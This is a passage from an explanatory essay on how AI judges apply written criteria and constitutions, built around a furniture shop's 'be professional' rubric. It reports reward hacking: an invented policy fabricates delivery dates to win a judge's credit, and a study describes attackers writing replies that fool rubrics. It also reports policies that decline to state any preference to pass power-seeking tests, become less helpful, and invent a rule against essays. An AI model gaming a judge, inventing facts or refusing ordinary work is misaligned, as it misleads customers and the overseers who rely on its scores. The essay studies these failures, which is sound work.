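With 300 replies per policy, the margin of error for a difference in the share of professional replies is about 8 percentage points. With 100, it would be about 14, so the 12-point gain from mild optimization in the earlier example could be mistaken for chance variation. A sample of 300 also has only a 5 percent chance of missing a kind of reply that makes up 1 percent of the total.

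Invented results might look like this:

| Measured on replies to new messages | Starting policy | Original score | Warmth subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, according to the manager | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Average warmth, from 1 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Average length in words | 90 | 118 | 94 |
| Promises a date that is not in the schedule | 4% | 5% | 19% |

The correction removed the extra warmth and most of the extra length, so the policy would pass a check of the targeted correlate. But it now invents delivery dates. People who give a precise date have usually looked it up, so a judge without the schedule gives credit for any date. This is harmful substitution, and subtracting points for dates would also penalize correct ones. The shop should keep using the policy trained on the original score for now, give both the judge and the policy the delivery schedule, and run the comparison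 again.

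## Stating values in words: what the evidence implies

The furniture shop's manager began checking the judge by writing down what "professional" requires. Developers of commercial models do something similar in much longer documents. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. To rank two replies, a judge has to apply the document's general words to a particular case. The judge has to fill in whatever those words leave open, and it can do so with an attribute that only correlates with what the document describes.

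### The case for relying on words

The text used to train a language model includes "professional" in a wide range of settings, and most current models could probably explain why a promise to look into the problem "soon" is poor customer service. If so, the author of a criterion can name the target attribute without defining it from scratch, because the model already has the concept. Substitution would then result mainly from weak judges and terse criteria, both of which can be improved.

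Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether one general principle could replace a list of specific ones. They trained one preference model, the kind of reward model described earlier, on AI judgments of which response was best for humanity, and another on principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The first model was nearly as good at rejecting those traits. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback, although its constitution did not list such harms. Crowdworkers rated a policy trained with the general principle almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed at specific harms.

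Only the largest models in the study, with 175 billion parameters, generalized this well. Current models are far more capable, so this part of the argument is probably stronger now.

When asked whether they would say a given statement, the policies trained on the broad principle answered "no" to almost everything, including a statement about welcoming immigrants. In longer answers, they explained that an AI system should not express opinions on such topics. "No" is also the safe answer in tests for a desire for power, so a policy could pass by declining to state any preference. Kundu and colleagues concluded that these yes-or-no tests were not very useful for such policies. The crowdworkers' ratings don't have this weakness, but the policies may still have learned neutrality as a correlate of "best for humanity". Without human feedback on helpfulness, a version of the policy also became steadily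 less helpful.

Giving reasons for a criterion might further narrow how it is read. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours cultivating good judgment over setting clear rules and decision procedures, though it includes a few hard constraints. It replaces an earlier list of standalone principles because, Anthropic argues, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways if they are to generalize to new situations. Anthropic grants that specific rules can make behaviour more predictable, but compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment instead of a rigid checklist.

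The shop could also give a reason for its criterion, such as that customers must be able to plan around the reply. A judge can then work out that "soon" is inadequate and that a named contact helps, and can apply the reason to problems the manager never listed. But Anthropic presents its approach of explaining principles as a belief, without an experiment that compares explained and unexplained principles. The closest training evidence comes from Ye and Benton, whose judge was harder to exploit when it learned from an expert's written comments as well as scores. Those comments were about particular outputs, so they do not show that reasons attached to a general principle would have the same effect.

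### The same constitution, different verdicts

Even if a judge understands every principle on a list, the list may not specify how to combine them. Suppose the shop asks for correct information, courtesy and concern for the customer. The competent furniture reply wins on the first principle and the gushing one on the other two. A judge that counts principles chooses the gushing reply, while a judge that prioritizes correct information chooses the competent one. Counting also gives extra weight to any correlate that several principles share, so warmth counts twice here, once under courtesy and once under concern.

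Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the way principles are combined affects which reply is chosen. They used Inverse Constitutional AI to infer principles from three collections of preferences, with six language models and up to 30 principles per constitution. In one condition, a model read the whole constitution and chose a reply. In another, a model voted for a reply under each principle separately, and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on 73.4 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. If each pair has one correct answer under the constitution, at least one method must be wrong on 13 percent of pairs or more.

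Majority voting is a crude way to apply a constitution, and sensible judges may disagree less. The comparison between models avoids this problem because it concerns one principle at a time. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they chose the same reply 72.2 percent of the time, while a single model agreed with its own earlier vote 80.5 percent of the time. If random slips are equally common in every model and every case, these figures imply that two models have settled readings that conflict in about 14 percent of cases, and that the rest of their disagreement comes from each model's inconsistency with itself.

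Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak ones and using examples of where others had succeeded or failed to rewrite them. Agreement between the whole-constitution judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4 percent. But agreement between different models on individual principles rose only to 73.0 percent, and they agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied. The better wording made it matter less how the principles were combined, but did little to make different models interpret a principle the same way.

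Language models had inferred these principles from unexplained preferences. A human-written constitution with clear priorities might leave less open to interpretation. Still, the results support Clifford and colleagues' recommendation to evaluate a constitution together with the judge that applies it. If the shop switches judges halfway through training, it may change the criterion even if the constitution's wording stays the same.

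### Preferences that stated criteria miss

People may also prefer things that never make it onto the list. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts whose reception was already known, such as papers that a conference had accepted and stories that readers had upvoted. They compared three ways to predict these outcomes:

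- programs that check a text automatically;
- written criteria that a language model scores, together with the programs;
- a full model that learns directly from the texts and outcomes, and can also use the scores.

The second method's advantage over the first measures how much of people's preferences they can state but a program cannot check. The full model's further advantage over the second method measures how much the criteria do not capture, which may be tacit knowledge.

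The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured 57 percent of the full model's improvement over guessing. In peer review, they captured 64 percent for paper prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations.

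Lengthening the list from 8 to 144 criteria raised the story score from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the 0.668 that Spangher and colleagues estimate an unlimited search would reach. Across tasks, better prompts for the criteria added at most 0.05, and an ideal judge added at most 0.031.

The full model's advantage need not come from good taste, because a model that learns from outcomes can also learn correlates. For the stories, Spangher and colleagues adjusted for 70 suspected spurious features, which lowered the full model's score by about 0.05, more than a third of the original gap. They estimate that 34 to 43 percent of the predictable preference for stories remains outside the criteria, but they do not claim that all of it is tacit knowledge.

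Two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. A rubric could easily include "clear" and "original", but part of the difficulty seems to be recognizing these qualities in a particular text, and adding the words does not solve that.

The missing preference affected which texts the predictors selected. When the full model and the criteria-based predictor ranked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. Spangher and colleagues did not train a policy, but they also used both predictors to rank stories and answers written by language models. The text ranked highest by the full model stood at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, whereas the text ranked highest by the criteria stood at only about the 60th by the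 full model. They interpret this as a sign that selecting for stated criteria loses unstated preferences. This is weaker evidence than the citation result, because the full model's inputs included the criteria's scores and nobody rated the generated texts.

The shop may have an easier task than a literary forum, because one manager's standard for complaint replies is probably easier to state than a crowd's taste in fiction. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks), and curated lists of the best stories showed no gap.

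### One broad principle or many narrow ones

Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. They also warned that a broad principle leaves interpretation to the AI and that the resulting model could fail unpredictably. Narrow principles at least let people inspect each quality separately.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, including factuality, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers and was instructed to assess each quality "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". A formula combined the 12 scores into one reward. Crowdworkers clearly preferred a Llama-2-7B policy trained this way to one trained with a single preference model. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the advantage was smaller for larger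 policies, so the method may help current models less.

Scoring each principle separately exposed a problem that a single overall score would have hidden. When Williams fitted the weights to recorded human preferences, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic replies. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new verdicts.

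The method's success doesn't show that the judge obeyed the instruction to ignore other qualities. Williams did not test a version without that instruction, and Hu and colleagues had found that a similar one barely helped GPT-3.5. Some of the 12 sets of verdicts still correlated fairly strongly. Changing whether the reward used the average, median or lowest score also made no detectable difference. One would expect this if the scores mostly rose and fell together, although the comparison of trained policies used a small model and could have missed modest differences.

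A long list of criteria can also make replies worse. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded so much required content that replies became longer and less accurate, even with a better judge. The shop could make the same mistake if it added ten items about what a reply must include and none about what it should leave out.

### Abstract words and observable conditions

The usual advice is to replace words like "helpful" with conditions that a judge can observe. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested such conditions by treating a rubric as part of a measuring instrument. The score depends on the judge, the prompt, the response and the rubric, so changing the rubric changes what the instrument measures, even if the judge stays the same. In their example, a judge asked for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when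 the policy allows 30 days.

The experiment measured how easily a writer could exploit each criterion. A language model read the criterion and made 500 attempts to write a reply that would score highly while violating its intent. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 10. For replies that scored 7 or more, a separate verifier, which did not see the scores, decided whether the violation was real. The *verified fool rate* is the share of all attempts that scored 7 or more and were confirmed as violations. The table also gives agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

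| Rubric | Verified fool rate | Agreement between judges | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four abstract criteria, such as "clarity" | 33.0% | 0.58 | 68.2% |
| About 20 concrete criteria | 46.4% | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| Concrete criteria, rewritten with agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.52 | 64.9% |
| Concrete criteria, rewritten for the lowest fool rate | 29.9% | 0.49 | 64.8% |

The concrete criteria were easier to exploit than the abstract ones. Roy and colleagues explain that a precise condition gives an attacker a precise target. If a criterion requires evidence for every claim, for instance, an attacker can add text that only looks like a citation. An abstract criterion is also harder to violate clearly, so the verifier has less to catch, and the low fool rate for "clarity" doesn't mean that a judge measures clarity well.

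The rewriting used a fixed set of edits, including stating when a criterion applies, listing features that earn no credit, capping the score after a serious error, and describing known tricks. For example, a criterion about appropriate register and terminology gained a note that needless formal vocabulary and borrowed jargon earn no credit. Such edits target correlates directly, but whoever writes them has to know which correlates to name.

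The exact fool rates are uncertain. In a small check, people confirmed only 16 of the 22 violations that the verifier flagged, and the verifier missed 3 of the 19 that people found. The drop after rewriting is more trustworthy than the individual rates because the same verifier assessed every rubric.

The last column gives less reason for optimism about rubrics in general. When asked for a direct verdict, all three judges predicted human preferences 2.4 to 2.8 points less accurately with the original concrete criteria than with no rubric. With criteria selected for their agreement with human preferences, the judges came back to within a point of their no-rubric accuracy. So for ordinary pairs, the written criteria added almost nothing to the judges' default idea of a good reply. A good rubric may matter more once a policy optimizes against it, but Roy and colleagues left training to future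 work.

### Rewriting "be professional"

The shop can combine these approaches, but every version has a weakness. The versions below are invented, and the last two columns are predictions from the evidence.

| Version | Correlate it helps to exclude | Correlate it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "Be professional." | Slang | Warmth, formal vocabulary |
| "Do what is best for the customer." | Stiff formality | Agreement, generous promises |
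| "Be competent, courteous and clear." | Rudeness | Warmth, which can raise all three scores |
| "Judge competence only, however pleasant the reply is." | Warmth, if the judge obeys | Confident tone, technical detail |
| "Give a delivery date and name a contact." | Empty assurances | Invented dates, irrelevant facts |
| "Let the customer plan what to do next." | Sympathy without information | Long lists of possible next steps |
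| Contrast cases: a curt but competent reply beats a warm but useless one | Warmth | Curtness, or anything else the winning replies share |

Unlike most ordinary comparisons, contrast cases separate warmth from competence, but the set needs variety. If the competent reply is always the shorter one, the judge may learn to reward brevity. The shop should include pairs in which a warm, competent reply beats a curt, useless one, and others in which both replies are the same length.

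A fuller criterion might read:

> This applies to replies about damaged, late or missing orders. The score measures how well the reply lets the customer plan what to do next, based on the attached warranty and delivery schedule. A full score requires the correct warranty terms, a delivery date that matches the schedule and a real contact. If the schedule has no date, the reply should say so and tell the customer when they will hear more. Thanks, apologies, formal wording and length earn no points. A reply scores at most 2 out of 10 if it makes a promise the documents don't support, and at most 4 if it is rude.

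This version specifies what the judge should check and includes the documents it needs. It still requires a minimum standard of courtesy, but courtesy can no longer make up for a false promise. It does not make the judge reliable, because the judge might still accept any date without looking at the schedule, so the shop needs to test it with edited replies. And because the criterion doesn't cover refunds, a policy could offer them too freely or never mention them.

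### When people have no settled standard

The rewriting assumes that the manager knows what "professional" should mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback may not reflect a settled view. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. They also construct preferences on the spot, so different wording or order can change their answers.

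People may also use the same word for different attributes. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, so an attribute that only correlates with helpfulness for one person may be what another means by the word. Repeating the questions would not reveal this difference if each person answered the same way every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistency in two sets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Missing opinions may not explain all of the 18.6 percent, because removing any group of annotators would change some close majorities, and inconsistent people may also differ from others in their values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real, especially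 when one response is clearly better. Signs of a real preference include giving the same answer over time and across equivalent wordings.

The shop can test its manager this way by having the manager judge 50 of the same replies again a month after the first round, in a new order and without the earlier verdicts. If the manager keeps reversing verdicts on warm but vague replies, a better description of the old standard won't help, because there is no stable standard to describe. But the manager has the authority to choose one, and can decide while writing the criterion that a delivery date matters more than sympathy. A developer who claims to measure the public's values can't so easily resolve unstable judgments by choosing a standard.

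Some vagueness in a criterion is worth keeping even when its author has a clear view of what they want. Suppose a customer writes that the broken table was for a funeral reception the next day. A reply that correctly says a new leg will arrive in two weeks would meet several items on a checklist and still be inadequate. A judge that interprets "professional" well could favour a reply that finds a loan table, although no rule mentions one. This flexibility is the strength of the approach Anthropic describes, but it also lets a judge reward sympathy in place of competent help.

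Human institutions have the same difficulty. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The shop could likewise leave part of the criterion unspecified and have the manager regularly check the judge's verdicts on new cases against their own. This is more promising when the manager can correct the judge during training than when a policy trains for a long time against a fixed judge.

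### A misunderstood value or a misplaced reward

A policy may write gushing replies because it hasn't learned what the shop means by "professional". Or it may have learned the meaning well enough, but also learned that gushing earns a higher score. Better wording can help in the first case, but in the second it helps only if it changes the judge's verdicts, because the policy learns from those verdicts.

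The policy that invented a rule against essays presumably knew what the user wanted. But a correlate can also come from the wording of an instruction alone. Models told to be honest used "rather than" more often, without any training on that instruction.

The judge can fail in the same two ways. It may have the wrong idea of professionalism, or it may define the word correctly and still score replies by warmth. Asking for a definition won't distinguish these failures, and the judge's explanation of a verdict may leave out what influenced that verdict. The judge's verdicts on contrast cases are better evidence.

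To find out which problem it has, the shop can show the policy both furniture replies, ask which one better fits the full criterion, and compare the answer with how the policy writes. It should do this before and after training, because training may change the policy's answers as well as its style. If the starting policy already picks the gushing reply, the shop should clarify the criterion or add contrast cases. If the trained policy picks the competent reply but still writes gushing ones, the shop should first check that the policy has the delivery schedule and the warranty. If it has both, the shop should change how it scores replies.
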